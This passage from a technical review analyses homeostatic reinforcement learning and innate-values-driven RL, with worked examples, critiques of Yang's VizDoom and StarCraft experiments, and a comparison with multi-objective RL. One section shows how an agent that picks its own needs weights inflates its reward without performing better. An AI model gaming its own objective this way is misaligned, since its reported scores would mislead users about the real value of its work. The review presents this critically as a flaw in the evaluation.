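The bracket contains the discounted sum of drives. No policy can change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so if the last term is zero, the policy with the most reward is the one with the smallest discounted sum of drives. The equation holds for every path, so it also holds on average when outcomes depend on chance. Since drive is never negative, the total discounted reward can't exceed D₀. This cap matters when an agent tries to get reward by cheating.

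The last term is zero if the path ends at the set point, which Keramati and Gutkin's proof assumes. It also vanishes over an infinite horizon if the drive stays below some fixed limit. If neither condition holds, the two goals can conflict. Consider an animal with a food deficit of 2, a squared drive, γ = 0.9 and only two steps:

- It eats two units at once and then loses them again, so its drive goes from 4 to 0 and back to 4. Its discounted drive is 3.6 and its discounted reward is 0.4.
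- It waits and then eats one unit, so its drive goes from 4 to 4 to 1. Its discounted drive is 4.9 and its discounted reward is 2.7.

The second plan earns more reward although it involves more drive, because the calculation stops before the first animal can eat again.

The proof works for any bounded function D of the internal state, whether or not D has anything to do with health. Another eLife reviewer similarly noted that the result holds only given Keramati and Gutkin's definition of drive, and they added "Within this framework" to their abstract. So the proof establishes that the two objectives agree once someone has chosen a drive function. Experiments are needed to show whether an animal's body has such set points or exponents.

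### Why the agent has to discount

If γ = 1, the bracket drops out and the total reward is D₀ − D_T. Every path between the same two internal states then yields the same total reward, including one that takes the animal close to death on the way. Keramati and Gutkin compare drive to height on a hill, where a walker's total descent minus total ascent depends only on where the walk begins and ends.

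Discounting makes total reward depend on the order of events. Suppose an animal with a food deficit of 2 will gain one unit and lose one unit. If it gains first, its rewards are 3 and then −3, which add up to 0.3 at γ = 0.9. If it loses first, they are −5 and then 5, which add up to −0.5. Without discounting, both totals are zero. Keramati and Gutkin therefore predict that animals will take the outcome that reduces a deviation before the one that increases it.

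Keramati and Gutkin originally presented this as an explanation of why animals discount the future. A reviewer found the argument bizarre, because an animal whose temperature reaches 45°C can't return to 37°C, and the problem of rewarding that round trip exists only in the formalism. The reviewer thought it more plausible that animals discount because the future is uncertain. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation.

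The reviewer's objection seems right about animals. The agent needs discounting here because its reward is a change in drive. If the reward were minus the drive after each step, the two orders in the example would earn −5 and −13 even without discounting (γ = 1). The argument is a good reason to discount when using this reward, but it doesn't show why evolution would have made animals impatient.

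In response to the point about 45°C, Keramati and Gutkin also simulated an agent that starts 30 units from its set point without knowing which states are good. Each step moves its internal state up or down by one unit. A long run of moves in one direction is unlikely, and each outward move brings a penalty that makes the agent less likely to repeat it. Over a million trials, one agent never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that each made 1,500 moves, the largest deviation was 61 units. Agents also stayed within bounds without discounting, so in practice local learning kept them safe, not γ. But the reward doesn't encode the fatal limit. If that limit were 50 units, at least one of these agents would have died.

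### A large guide and a small penalty

The same result follows from a theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that they never do so if they have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential Φ is any function of the state. Setting Φ = −D splits the homeostatic reward into two parts:

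D(h) − D(h′) = [D(h) − γD(h′)] − (1 − γ)D(h′)

The part in brackets is a shaping reward of this kind, so it guides learning but has no effect on which policy is best. That depends entirely on the second part, a small penalty for whatever drive remains after the step. When an animal with a deficit of 2 eats one unit at γ = 0.9, the shaping part is 3.1 and the penalty is 0.1, so nearly all of the reward is shaping. At γ = 1, the penalty disappears and only shaping remains, which also explains why the undiscounted agent is indifferent between paths.

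An agent that received only the penalty would therefore have the same best policies. The two rewards differ in how they affect learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with a shaping reward makes the same updates as an agent that has no shaping reward but starts with Q-values set from the potential. Rewarding drive reduction is thus like starting the agent with an estimate of −D for every state, so that it treats hungry states as worse than sated ones before it has any experience.

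This can help a great deal when food is many steps away, but it doesn't always. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial Q-values and on its other rewards. For homeostatic agents, *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida et al., 2021) compared several rewards from earlier work and found that the difference in drive performed best.

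### Acting before the need arises

Hull's theory has trouble with an animal that eats before it is hungry or shivers before it is cold, since it has no need to relieve. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, such an action can pay off later. Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 example is an animal at normal temperature that notices a cue for cold. The cold will lower its temperature by l degrees, and the animal can first raise its temperature by k degrees by shivering. Its temperature is then k degrees too high, next l − k degrees too low, and finally normal again. Its total reward is

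−(1 − γ)[D(k) + γD(l − k)]

Suppose an animal at its ideal temperature loses l = 2 degrees to the cold and returns to the ideal one step later. The drive is the squared deviation from the ideal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Without shivering, the total discounted reward is −0.36. If the animal first warms itself by 1 degree, the total is −0.19. The best amount of warming is k = γl/(1 + γ), or about 0.95 degrees, and it approaches half of l as γ approaches 1. A less patient animal shivers less, and at γ = 0.5 the best k is a third of l.

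The animal shivers early only because the squared drive makes one deviation of 2 degrees worse than two deviations of 1 degree. If drive were proportional to the deviation, the quantity to minimise would be k + γ(l − k), which is smallest when k is zero, and the animal would wait for the cold before shivering. A model's ability to explain anticipation therefore depends on its exponents as well as on learning.

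The best route back to a set point can be indirect. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of an infection, which triggers immune signals and then a fever. The fever moves body temperature away from its set point but helps the immune signals return to theirs, so a policy that minimises drive over the long run may allow the fever.

### Deprivation times outcome

Earlier models made reward depend on the body with a simpler rule, which multiplies the size of the outcome by the level of deprivation. Keramati and Gutkin show that this rule approximates theirs. For one need with deficit d and a squared drive,

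r = d² − (d − K)² = 2dK − K²

If the meal K is small compared with the deficit, the last term hardly matters, and the reward is about 2dK, which is proportional to deprivation times outcome. With several needs, the approximation is r ≈ −K · ∇D(h), where the gradient ∇D lists how fast the drive changes with each bodily quantity. With a single need, the multiplier on K grows as the deficit to the power n/m − 1, so it is exactly proportional to the deficit only when n = 2m.

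Dropping the K² term changes the reward little for small meals but a lot for large ones. At deficit 2, the simple rule gives five units of food a reward of 20, whereas the exact value is −5. The simple rule also produces no risk aversion, because reward rises linearly with the amount eaten. If the rule multiplies food by hunger alone, it ignores competition between needs. Using the gradient of the full drive preserves some of that competition. With a water deficit of 3, the approximate reward for one unit of food at food deficit 2 falls from 4 to 1.62, while the exact reward falls from 3 to 0.79.

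Keramati and Gutkin credit Konidaris and Barto's earlier work in robotics with using differences in drive as reward, and see their own contribution as a formal definition of drive that allows proofs. In *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, Konidaris and Barto (2006) represented a robot's goals, which may conflict, as a set of drives whose priorities change during its lifetime. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, describe these priorities as weights that favor resources that are hard to reach. They leave such weights out of their own model because an agent can learn which resources are scarce by exploring.

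Changing weights also need care because they invalidate the proof that maximising reward minimises drive. Suppose an agent's weight on hunger is 1 while it goes without food and its drive rises from 0 to 4, and 2 when it eats and its drive falls back to 0. Ignoring discounting, it loses 4 and gains 8, so it gets a net reward of 4 by going hungry at the right time. With a fixed drive function, the loss and gain would cancel, as the proof requires.

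A learner that knows which outcome each action brings can put its new deficit into the formula and recompute the reward, as Mollenauer's rats seemed to do when they slowed down at once. A habit learner can't do this because it stores only a value for each action, not its outcome. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it instead multiplies all its stored values by D(new)/D(old) when its internal state changes. This reproduces Hull's general drive but only roughly corrects the values. If an animal learned that a unit of food is worth 3 at deficit 2, the rule gives 6.75 at deficit 3, although the true value is 5. When hunger increases, the rule would also raise the value of looking for water, which should fall.

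### Taste and nutrition

Because food takes time to correct a deficit, a reward for the fall in drive arrives late, even if the internal state includes stomach contents. The delay makes it harder for the animal to learn which action earned the reward. Keramati and Gutkin's solution is to let the animal estimate a meal's effect from its taste, smell and other sensory properties. If K̂ is the estimate and K is the actual effect, the reward and the body follow different equations:

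r = D(h) − D(h + K̂)
h′ = h + K

The animal receives the reward when it tastes the food, but its body changes according to the food's actual nutritional content. The association between taste and nutrition may come from evolution or from the animal's own experience.

This separates reward from satiation. Suppose an animal has a food deficit of 2. If food goes directly into its stomach without being tasted, the estimated effect K̂ is 0 and the actual effect K is 1, so the animal receives no reward although its deficit falls. A calorie-free sweetener that tastes like a unit of food gives the animal a reward of 3 but leaves its deficit at 2. The next sip therefore gives a reward of 3 again, and if the estimate never improves, the animal can keep drinking indefinitely without meeting its need or losing interest. Experiments on tube-fed animals support the distinction between tasting food and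 filling the stomach.

Keramati and Gutkin note that the link between reward and stability holds only if K̂ is an unbiased estimate of K, meaning it is right on average. If the drive function is curved, an unbiased estimate isn't quite enough. Suppose a food contains either nothing or two units, with equal probability, and always tastes like one unit. At deficit 2, the taste earns a reward of 3, but drive falls by only 2 on average. The animal therefore overvalues the food and loses its aversion to the risk, even though its estimate is unbiased. For the proof to hold exactly, the animal needs the average drive after the meal, which depends on how much the food varies.

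### A model of overeating

Some food is rewarding even to an animal that has had enough. Keramati and Gutkin represent this with an additional reward T for very palatable food, such as food rich in fat or sugar, that doesn't depend on need:

r = D(h) − D(h + K) + T

With a single need and a squared drive, the deficit is d = h* − h, and the reward becomes

r = 2dK − K² + T = 2K[d + T/(2K)] − K²

This is exactly the reward that ordinary food would give if the deficit were larger by T/(2K). That difference can be interpreted as a rise in the set point or as the amount by which the animal underestimates its energy level.

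For example, let T = 4 and K = 1, so the shift is 2. Ordinary food eaten at the set point would earn −1 because it overshoots. Palatable food earns 3 for the first unit beyond the set point, 1 for the second and −1 for the third, so the animal stops 2 units above its true set point. If each portion contains 2 units of energy and T is still 4, the shift is only 1. Overeating in this model depends on how palatable the food is relative to its nutritional content.

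Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that started 50 units below the set point. Agents given ordinary food settled at the set point, while those given palatable food with the same energy content settled above it and ate more in total. When both foods were available, the agents preferred the palatable one and again settled above the set point.

The derivation shows exactly how a reward that ignores need can look like a body defending the wrong weight. It explains less about why some foods have a large T. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that palatable food acts on the brain's opioid and dopamine systems, but they treat the strength of that effect as a given in their model.

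### Bodies that change continuously

In the original model, the internal state changes only when an action has an outcome. An agent that reached its set point could stay there by doing nothing, although a real animal burns energy even while it rests. Time also passes in equal steps, so γ expresses a preference for one action over a later one without regard to how long either takes. Laurencon and colleagues address both problems by letting time run continuously. The body and the surroundings change according to

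dz = f(z, u, t) dt + g(z, t) dS

where z combines the agent's deviations from its set points with its external state, and u is the effect of its action. The function f includes metabolism and other changes that occur without any action. The last term adds random disturbances.

Reward is now the rate at which drive falls, −dD/dt. The proof is the continuous counterpart of the earlier one and uses integration by parts. If V is the total discounted reward from now on and J is the total discounted drive, then

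V = D(now) + ln(γ) · J

Since γ is below 1, ln(γ) is negative, so maximising V minimises J. At γ = 0.9, ln(γ) is about −0.105, close to the −0.1 that multiplies the drives in the discrete-time version. As before, the bodily quantities must stay bounded so that the term at infinity vanishes.

Q-learning becomes unreliable when time steps are very small, so Laurencon and colleagues use the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous form of the Bellman equation:

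−ln(γ) · J*(z) = minₐ [D + ∇J*(z) · f(z, uₐ)]

Here J* is the lowest achievable discounted drive from the state z. The agent chooses the action that minimizes the sum of its current drive and the rate of change of its future drive. It is given its drive function from the start but has to learn how its body and surroundings respond. It uses one neural network to estimate f and another to estimate J.

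They tested this on a simulated agent in a flat enclosure with four resources. The agent also grew tired. It couldn't run above one level of muscle fatigue or walk above a higher one, and lack of sleep could eventually force it to sleep. The internal state therefore affected what the agent could do as well as what it found rewarding. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses the term "vulnerability" for this kind of loop, in which an agent in poor condition has more trouble looking after itself and its condition can get worse as a result. After training, the agent's estimates of future drive were lowest near whichever resource it lacked, which suggests that it had learned where to go for each need.

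A later version by Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, used two resources with set points of 1 and 2. The agent began with very little of either, and its internal levels fell below zero while it explored. The first resource began to approach its set point by about 6,000 iterations and the second by about 8,000, and both stayed close to their set points in runs of up to 14,000. The equations can therefore support learning in a body that constantly runs down. The result is weak evidence about survival, however, because the agent learned from states that a real animal could not have lived through. Neither simulation included random disturbances, and both papers warn that learning may fail to converge when there are many internal variables.

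### Fixed set points, visible needs and missing variables

Keramati and Gutkin treat set points as constant. They suggest that set points which adapt to experience could explain drug tolerance, because a rising set point would make the same dose less satisfying. But if the set point drifts towards the body's current condition, drive falls without any change in the body, and the formula counts this as a reward. A modeller therefore has to include the set point in h and decide whether changes in it should count towards reward. Small changes in the set point may also have a large effect on behaviour. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) found that a simulated forager switched suddenly from one strategy to another as the set point changed, even though the environment stayed the same.

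Some physiologists doubt that the body has set points. They think a stable weight may just be the level at which opposing processes balance, called a settling point. Keramati and Gutkin answer that one can write down an energy function for such a system, with its minimum at the settling point, and use it as the drive. But many functions have the same minimum and give different rewards for the same movement toward it, so the settling point alone doesn't determine what an animal finds rewarding.

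The original theory also assumes that the agent observes its needs exactly. Keramati and Gutkin propose dropping this assumption to study disorders of self-perception such as anorexia nervosa. The table of rewards suggests how misperceiving a need could lead an animal to avoid eating. At a true food deficit of 2, a unit of food should be worth 3, but an animal that perceives no deficit would compute a reward of −1. The drive function is also symmetrical, so being above the set point is as bad as being the same amount below it, which is unlikely to be true of temperature or blood sugar.

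The theory's most serious limit is that some rewards don't correspond to any regulated variable. Keramati and Gutkin give social rewards and novelty as examples, and acknowledge that parents may sacrifice their own stability for their offspring. Later researchers have tried to extend the theory by finding new regulated variables. Yoshida and colleagues describe a proposal that people's financial targets act as set points for money. They also cite evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates hunger and temperature, track an animal's social state. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* applies the same drive-reduction reward to agents that help one another.

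Whether these extensions explain anything depends on how researchers identify the new variable. An experimenter can measure blood sugar without watching what an animal eats, and might be able to measure the need for company in a similar way, using a neural signal of social isolation. If the only evidence for a need is the behaviour it is supposed to explain, Robert White's objection to the curiosity drive also applies to adding that need to h.

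## How does the innate-values model work, and do its results support it?

Innate-values-driven reinforcement learning (IVRL) lets an agent set how much each of its needs counts toward its reward, whereas homeostatic reinforcement learning fixes in advance how needs combine. Yang (2024) presents IVRL in *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling* as a model of agents whose rewards come from their own value systems and so differ between individuals. Yang tested two versions in a video game and reports that they generally outscored standard learning programs.

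### Needs weights and utilities

IVRL starts from an MDP with external and internal states. The internal state describes how much the agent currently values each of its needs. A critic inside the agent computes the reward. Each step goes as follows:

1. In state s, the agent generates a list of needs weights, w, from a function ω(w|s), and an action, a, from its policy π(a|s).
2. The action leads to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a) and yields a list of utilities, u, one for each need.
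3. The critic multiplies each utility by its weight and adds up the results. The reward is r = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, or w · u for short.

The same event can therefore be worth different amounts to different agents. In *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Yang (2024) gives the example of two agents that care about health, energy and teamwork. If their weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), a repair that adds one unit of health is worth 0.6 to the first agent and 0.1 to the second, while an order to join a team task is worth more to the second.

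Yang also writes the reward as the sum of all entries of the matrix product N × Uᵀ, where N holds the weights and U the utilities. For a single list of needs (one row), this equals w · u. With more than one row, the formula also multiplies the weights in one row by the utilities in another, which is probably unintended. The game experiments use a single list.

### Maslow, Alderfer and expected utility

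Yang takes the idea of mixed needs from psychology. *MotiveBench* (2025), a test of how language models reason about motives, lists the five levels of Abraham Maslow's hierarchy as physiological needs, safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualization. According to *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025), Maslow held that people must meet their fundamental needs before they satisfy more advanced ones. Clayton Alderfer's later theory has three needs: existence, relatedness and growth.

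IVRL takes the names of its needs from Maslow's hierarchy but not their order, so his theory doesn't constrain the model's mathematics. Nothing in w · u raises the weight on safety when the agent is in danger, or keeps the weight on achievement low until the agent is safe. Other researchers also use Maslow loosely. For example, *MultivationBench* (2026), another test of reasoning about motives, uses the levels as labels without assuming that people satisfy them in a strict sequence.

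Expected utility theory has a more direct role in Yang's account. The theory values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Yang equates w · u with this sum, which treats the needs weights as probabilities. An earlier version of the paper, *Rationality based Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning* (2024), has the same reward and the same two algorithms but doesn't use expected utility. The theory is therefore an interpretation of the algorithms, which don't depend on it.

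The interpretation doesn't fit well because a gamble has only one outcome, while an IVRL agent receives all its utilities on the same step. The weights represent how much the agent cares about each utility, not how likely it is. The agent can also choose its weights, whereas a gambler can't choose the odds.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a sounder way to read weights as probabilities. A result from 1980 treats the weights as a belief about which objective is the true one. The problem then becomes a partially observable MDP in which the agent never receives evidence about which one it is. This works mathematically, but it doesn't allow the agent to adopt whichever belief promises the most reward.

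### Learning weights and actions together

Because the reward depends on the weights, so do the values. Yang defines Q(s, w, a) as the return an agent can expect if it is in state s, has needs weights w and takes action a. Averaging over actions gives V(s, w), the value of the state under those weights. The best achievable values satisfy a version of the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, w, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, w′, a′)]

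E stands for the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over both w′ and a′. In ordinary Q-learning the maximum is over the next action alone.

Yang's first algorithm, IV-DQN, adapts the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate Q-values. At each step, the agent:

1. picks the weights and action with the highest estimated value, or occasionally picks both at random in order to explore;
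2. takes the action and computes r = w · u;
3. stores the state, action, weights, reward and next state in a memory;
4. draws a random batch of stored experiences and, for each one, computes the target r + γ max Q(s′, w′, a′);
5. adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to those targets.

The second algorithm, IV-A2C, adapts a method called advantage actor-critic (A2C). In A2C, one network chooses actions while another estimates how well the agent should expect to do. The difference between the actual and expected result is the advantage, and actions with a positive advantage become more likely. IV-A2C adds a third network that generates the needs weights. After each episode, the agent:

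1. adds up the discounted utilities that followed each step, using the value network's estimate for anything beyond a fixed number of steps;
2. subtracts the value network's estimate for that step to get the advantage;
3. updates the policy network in proportion to the advantage times the weights;
4. updates the needs network in proportion to the advantage times the probability of the action;
5. updates the value network to reduce its error.

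Yang derives these updates from the formula V(s) = Σ π(a|s) ω(w|s) u(s, a), summed over actions and weights. The formula makes sense only if ω is the weight on each need, so that V(s) is the average over actions of the weighted sum of utilities. Yang first defines ω differently, as the probability of generating a particular list of weights. Such probabilities add up to 1, so under that definition the sum over w would remove the needs from the formula.

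### The tests in VizDoom

VizDoom is a research platform built on the shooting game *Doom*. Yang used four scenarios and four utilities: health, ammunition, the environment's own reward (for example, for time survived) and number of enemies killed. Health and ammunition represent low-level needs, and the other two represent recognition and achievement. The benchmarks were DQN, its variant DDQN, A2C and PPO. Yang fixed their weights at 0.25 for each utility. The IVRL agents started with the same weights but could change them.

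| Scenario | Task | Size of action space | Final weights in IV-A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend the Center | Survive in the middle of a circle of monsters | 8 | Kills about 1 |
| Defend the Line | Survive against monsters on the far side of the map | 32 | Kills about 1 |
| Deadly Corridor | Get past three pairs of monsters and take a vest | 64 | Vest about 0.6, kills about 0.4 |
| Arena | Survive among various enemies | 128 | Kills about 1 |

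Yang reports that the IVRL agents had higher average scores than the benchmarks. IV-DQN did best in Arena, and IV-A2C did better than IV-DQN in the other three scenarios. In the two Defend scenarios, IV-DQN's weights stayed near their starting values, while IV-A2C's weights on everything except kills shrank to about zero.

Yang describes the IV-A2C agent as brave and fearless in the three survival scenarios, and compares its behaviour in the corridor to that of a military spy. An agent that gives no weight to its own health does fit the word "fearless". But this reverses Maslow's order, because the agent dropped its lowest needs and kept the highest. It may still have protected its health in practice, but only as a means of killing, since a dead agent can't kill anything.

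Yang found that the choice of utilities determined how fast the agents learned, and that a poor choice could make both the rewards and the weights oscillate widely. This is a serious practical limitation, because the designer has to choose the utilities before the agent can choose any weights.

### Cowards and heroes in StarCraft

Yang's multi-agent paper applies the model to small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, where each agent controls one unit. The three needs are winning the battle, shields and health. Yang defined three kinds of team, called coward, neutral and reckless, and trained each with three standard multi-agent algorithms (QMIX, IQL and QTRAN) on one map.

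With QMIX, the neutral team won most often, and IQL and QTRAN gave similar results. The reckless team lost many of its own units. The coward team lost more allies than the other teams with QMIX but saved more of them with IQL and QTRAN, so the effect of cowardice depended on the algorithm. Yang concludes that balancing individual and team needs leads to better performance at lower cost.

Yang kept the weights constant throughout these battles, so the experiment compares three handwritten reward functions and doesn't test whether agents can usefully generate their own.

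The weights used with QMIX and IQL are also odd. The weights on victory, shields and health were (1, −2.5, −2.5) for cowards, (1, −1, −1) for neutral agents and (1, 2.5, 2.5) for reckless ones. Yang defines reckless agents as caring far more about victory than about shields or health, yet their weight on victory is the smallest of the three. If the utilities measure damage, the negative weights make sense for cowards, because they lose reward when they are hit, but the positive weights reward reckless agents for getting hurt. The reckless team's poor results would then be weak evidence about teams that ignore damage, which would need weights of zero on shields and health.

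### What happens when an agent picks its own weights

The following argument is based on Yang's equations, but Yang doesn't report it. It assumes that no weight is negative and that the weights add up to 1. Yang doesn't state this rule, but the starting and final weights in VizDoom both fit it. The weights need some limit, since otherwise an agent could double its reward by doubling them.

Suppose an action yields utilities of u = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9). The reward is 0.375 with equal weights and 0.9 with all the weight on the fourth utility. No other weights give a higher reward, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it. If the agent is unsure what an action will yield, it should put all its weight on the utility with the highest expected value.

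Looking further ahead doesn't change this. In Yang's model, the next state depends on the current state and action but not on the weights. If ū(s, a) is the list of expected utilities, the value of a choice is

Q\*(s, w, a) = w · ū(s, a) + γE[v\*(s′)]

where v\*(s′) is the best value available from the next state. The weights appear only in the first term, so the agent can choose them for the present step without regard to the future. Choosing them as well as possible gives

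v\*(s) = maxₐ [maxₖ ūₖ(s, a) + γE[v\*(s′)]]

This is the Bellman equation for an ordinary MDP in which the reward is the largest expected utility. An IVRL agent that has learned perfectly therefore takes the same actions as a standard agent with that reward but no needs weights.

In effect, choosing the weights is a second action that changes only the agent's reward. A need in an augmented-state model changes by its own rule. Hunger, for example, lasts until the animal eats. An IVRL agent can immediately shift all its weight from kills to health, without penalty, when health yields more reward.

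The weights can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose that in a fight the agent loses 20 points of health, uses one round of ammunition, earns nothing from the environment and makes one kill, so that u = (−20, −1, 0, 1). The reward is −5 with equal weights and 1 with all the weight on kills. The agent therefore does best by giving health no weight when it is injured, whereas a model of need should give health more weight then. The units matter too, because scoring each kill as 100 instead of 1 makes it more likely that kills will get all the weight.

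Gradual learning tends toward the same extreme. Suppose the needs network uses softmax, a standard function that turns a score for each need into positive weights that add up to 1. If the network follows the gradient of the reward, a need's score rises when its utility is above the current weighted average and falls when it is below. In the first example, only the fourth utility is above the average of 0.375. As the fourth need's weight grows, the average rises and the other three utilities fall further below it, so the weight keeps shifting toward the fourth need alone.

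This argument predicts IV-A2C's final weights in three of the four scenarios. Any reward-maximising agent that could freely choose its weights would end up at such an extreme, so these results are weak evidence that the agent developed a brave personality. Deadly Corridor is harder to explain. The agent might put all its weight on the vest in some states and all of it on kills in others, which would average out to 0.6 and 0.4. Or the two utilities might be nearly equal, or training might have stopped too early. Records of the weights in each state would help to settle this. The theory also doesn't describe IV-DQN, whose weights hardly moved in two scenarios, which suggests that it didn't find the best weights by its own standard.

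### Are the scores comparable?

If each agent's score is its own weighted reward, an IVRL agent can beat a benchmark without playing any better. Suppose two agents play identically and both produce u = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9). An agent with fixed equal weights would score 0.375, while one that puts all its weight on the largest value would score 0.9. Yang's paper reports average scores without defining them, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from better play.

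Even the ranking of two agents can reverse when the weights change. If agent A produces utilities of 0.5 on every need and agent B produces the list above, B scores 0.9 by its own weights, compared with 0.5 for A. If a judge weights every need equally for both agents, A wins by 0.5 to 0.375.

Comparing all the agents on a common measure, such as the number of kills, removes this problem, but the agents have still been trained toward different goals. A benchmark agent with weights of 0.25 is trained partly to save health and ammunition, while IV-A2C is trained almost entirely for kills, so IV-A2C would be expected to kill more enemies. The missing control is a standard A2C agent with its weights fixed from the start at the values that IV-A2C ended up with. If that agent did as well as IV-A2C, the benefit would come from those particular weights, and a designer could enter them by hand. If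 IV-A2C did better, adjusting the weights during training would have some value of its own.

Running this control should be feasible because the code is public in is3rlab's *Innate-Values-driven RL Based Cognitive Modeling*, a repository from Yang's laboratory. The repository also lists the paper as accepted at a 2025 IEEE conference. As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication.

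Researchers who work with several objectives have ways to make such comparisons fair. Hayes and colleagues recommend judging agents by their usefulness to a user, and describe two measures that do this without using an agent's own standard. The expected utility metric averages an agent's performance over the weights that users might have. If all possible weightings are equally likely, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.375. Maximal utility loss is based on the worst-served user. Someone who cares only about the first need loses 0.4 by getting B instead of A, and someone who cares only about the fourth loses 0.4 by getting A instead of B, so the agents tie.

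### Weights that come from a user

IVRL looks a lot like multi-objective reinforcement learning, which also keeps a separate reward for each objective and combines them with weights. The basic model in multi-objective reinforcement learning is the multi-objective MDP, in which each step yields a list of rewards instead of a single number. A policy then has a separate value for each objective, so one policy may be better on one objective and worse on another, and neither is best without further information.

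That information comes from a utility function, which turns the list into one number. In the linear case, this is a weighted sum with positive weights that add up to 1. Hayes and colleagues want the weights to reflect the user's priorities. They object to engineers combining everything into one reward from the start, because the engineers then have to guess what the user wants. A single reward also makes behaviour hard to explain. If a robot breaks a vase, learning that swerving would have raised the risk of hitting the dog by 0.5% is more helpful than learning that it would have reduced some overall score. IVRL's separate utilities also make behaviour easier to explain.

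Because a user's priorities may change, an agent can learn a collection of policies, called a convex coverage set, that includes a best one for every possible list of weights. The agent can then switch policies without retraining when the priorities change. However, a weighted sum can't represent every preference. For instance, a commuter whose employer fines every late arrival can't make up for one late day by arriving early on another, so the commuter cares about each trip rather than the average.

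Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, developed an algorithm that resembles IV-DQN at first sight. (This is Runzhe Yang, not Qin Yang.) Their envelope Q-learning trains one network that takes the state and a preference ω as input and returns a list of values for each action. When it computes a target, it also takes a maximum over actions and preferences:

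max ω · Q(s′, a′, ω′), over a′ and ω′

The difference is that ω stays fixed. The agent uses ω′ only to look up good policies it found while training under other preferences, and it evaluates each one by ω, the preference it was given.

For example, suppose an agent can choose between two policies that score (1, 8) and (6, 2) on two objectives, and the user's weights are (0.8, 0.2). The first policy is worth 2.4 to the user and the second is worth 5.2, so the agent picks the second. An agent that could choose its own weights would put all the weight on the second objective and pick the first policy. It would score 8 by its own weights, but the user would still get only 2.4.

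Runzhe Yang and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind lead to the best values for every preference. In tests on the game *Super Mario Bros.* with random preferences, their agent achieved about twice the average utility of an earlier method that considers one preference at a time. The agent could also infer a hidden preference from a few trials.

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), a survey that Qin Yang cites, argues that an agent should always aim to maximise the user's utility. That standard suits a machine that works for someone, but an animal has no user, so a model of its motivation can rightly place the weights inside the agent. The model still needs something other than the pursuit of reward to set those weights.

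### Giving the weights a rule of their own

Recent models differ in where their weights or needs come from. The household agent in *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) has a fixed "persona", a list of weights on seven values adapted from Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), a motivation signal depends on battery level and mission time, and the designers set the importance of each by trial and error.

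A third approach infers the weights from behaviour. The algorithm in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a guess at an agent's weights and works out how an agent with those weights would act. It then compares how often the simulated agent and the real one take each action in each state, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. None of these methods lets an agent raise its score by redefining what it wants.

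The simulated people in *Simulating Generative Social Agents* have needs that change over time, in line with drive-reduction theory, and a language model judges how each event affects them. Qin Yang's multi-agent paper also describes innate values that change as an agent satisfies its needs, but the IVRL algorithms leave this out. Adding it would mean replacing the free choice of the weights w with a rule that updates them based on their current values and what has just happened. The weights would then be a proper internal state, and the augmented model would still be an MDP.

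One simple rule is to let each weight grow over time and fall when the agent meets the need. If the reward is still w · u, this isn't quite enough to make the agent meet its needs regularly. Suppose the weight on food starts at zero and rises by 0.1 per step, and a meal has a utility of 1 and resets the weight to zero. Ten meals in ten steps earn 0.1 each, for a total of 1, and one meal after ten steps also earns 1. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains nothing by eating more often, because hunger raises the value of food without itself reducing the reward.

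*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) uses a reward that avoids this. Its agents have four needs, h, for viewing, picking up, dropping and toggling objects. Each need starts at 0.5 and stays between 0 and 1. It grows by a fixed amount g per step and falls by a fixed amount s when the matching event occurs. In addition to their task reward, the agents receive the fall in V(h) = Σ wₖhₖ², a weighted sum of the squared needs. The weights are constants that the agents can't adjust.

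For one need with w = 1, g = 0.05 and s = 0.3, an agent that picks something up lowers the need from 0.5 to 0.25 and gets a reward of about 0.19. Doing it again immediately earns about 0.06, and a third time earns nothing because the need is already at zero. If the agent does nothing at the start, the need grows to 0.55 and the reward is about -0.05. The agent is therefore penalized for neglecting a need, and meeting one need makes the others relatively more urgent.

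This leads to behaviour like that of Yoshida and colleagues' homeostatic agents, which have to keep using a known source of water while they explore for food. An agent with free weights could value only water and stay where it is.

This repair makes IVRL very similar to homeostatic reinforcement learning with several needs. The main difference is that Yang's list includes needs such as achievement, which, unlike hunger, have no obvious bodily measure.

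## What happens when the internal state is what the agent has learned?

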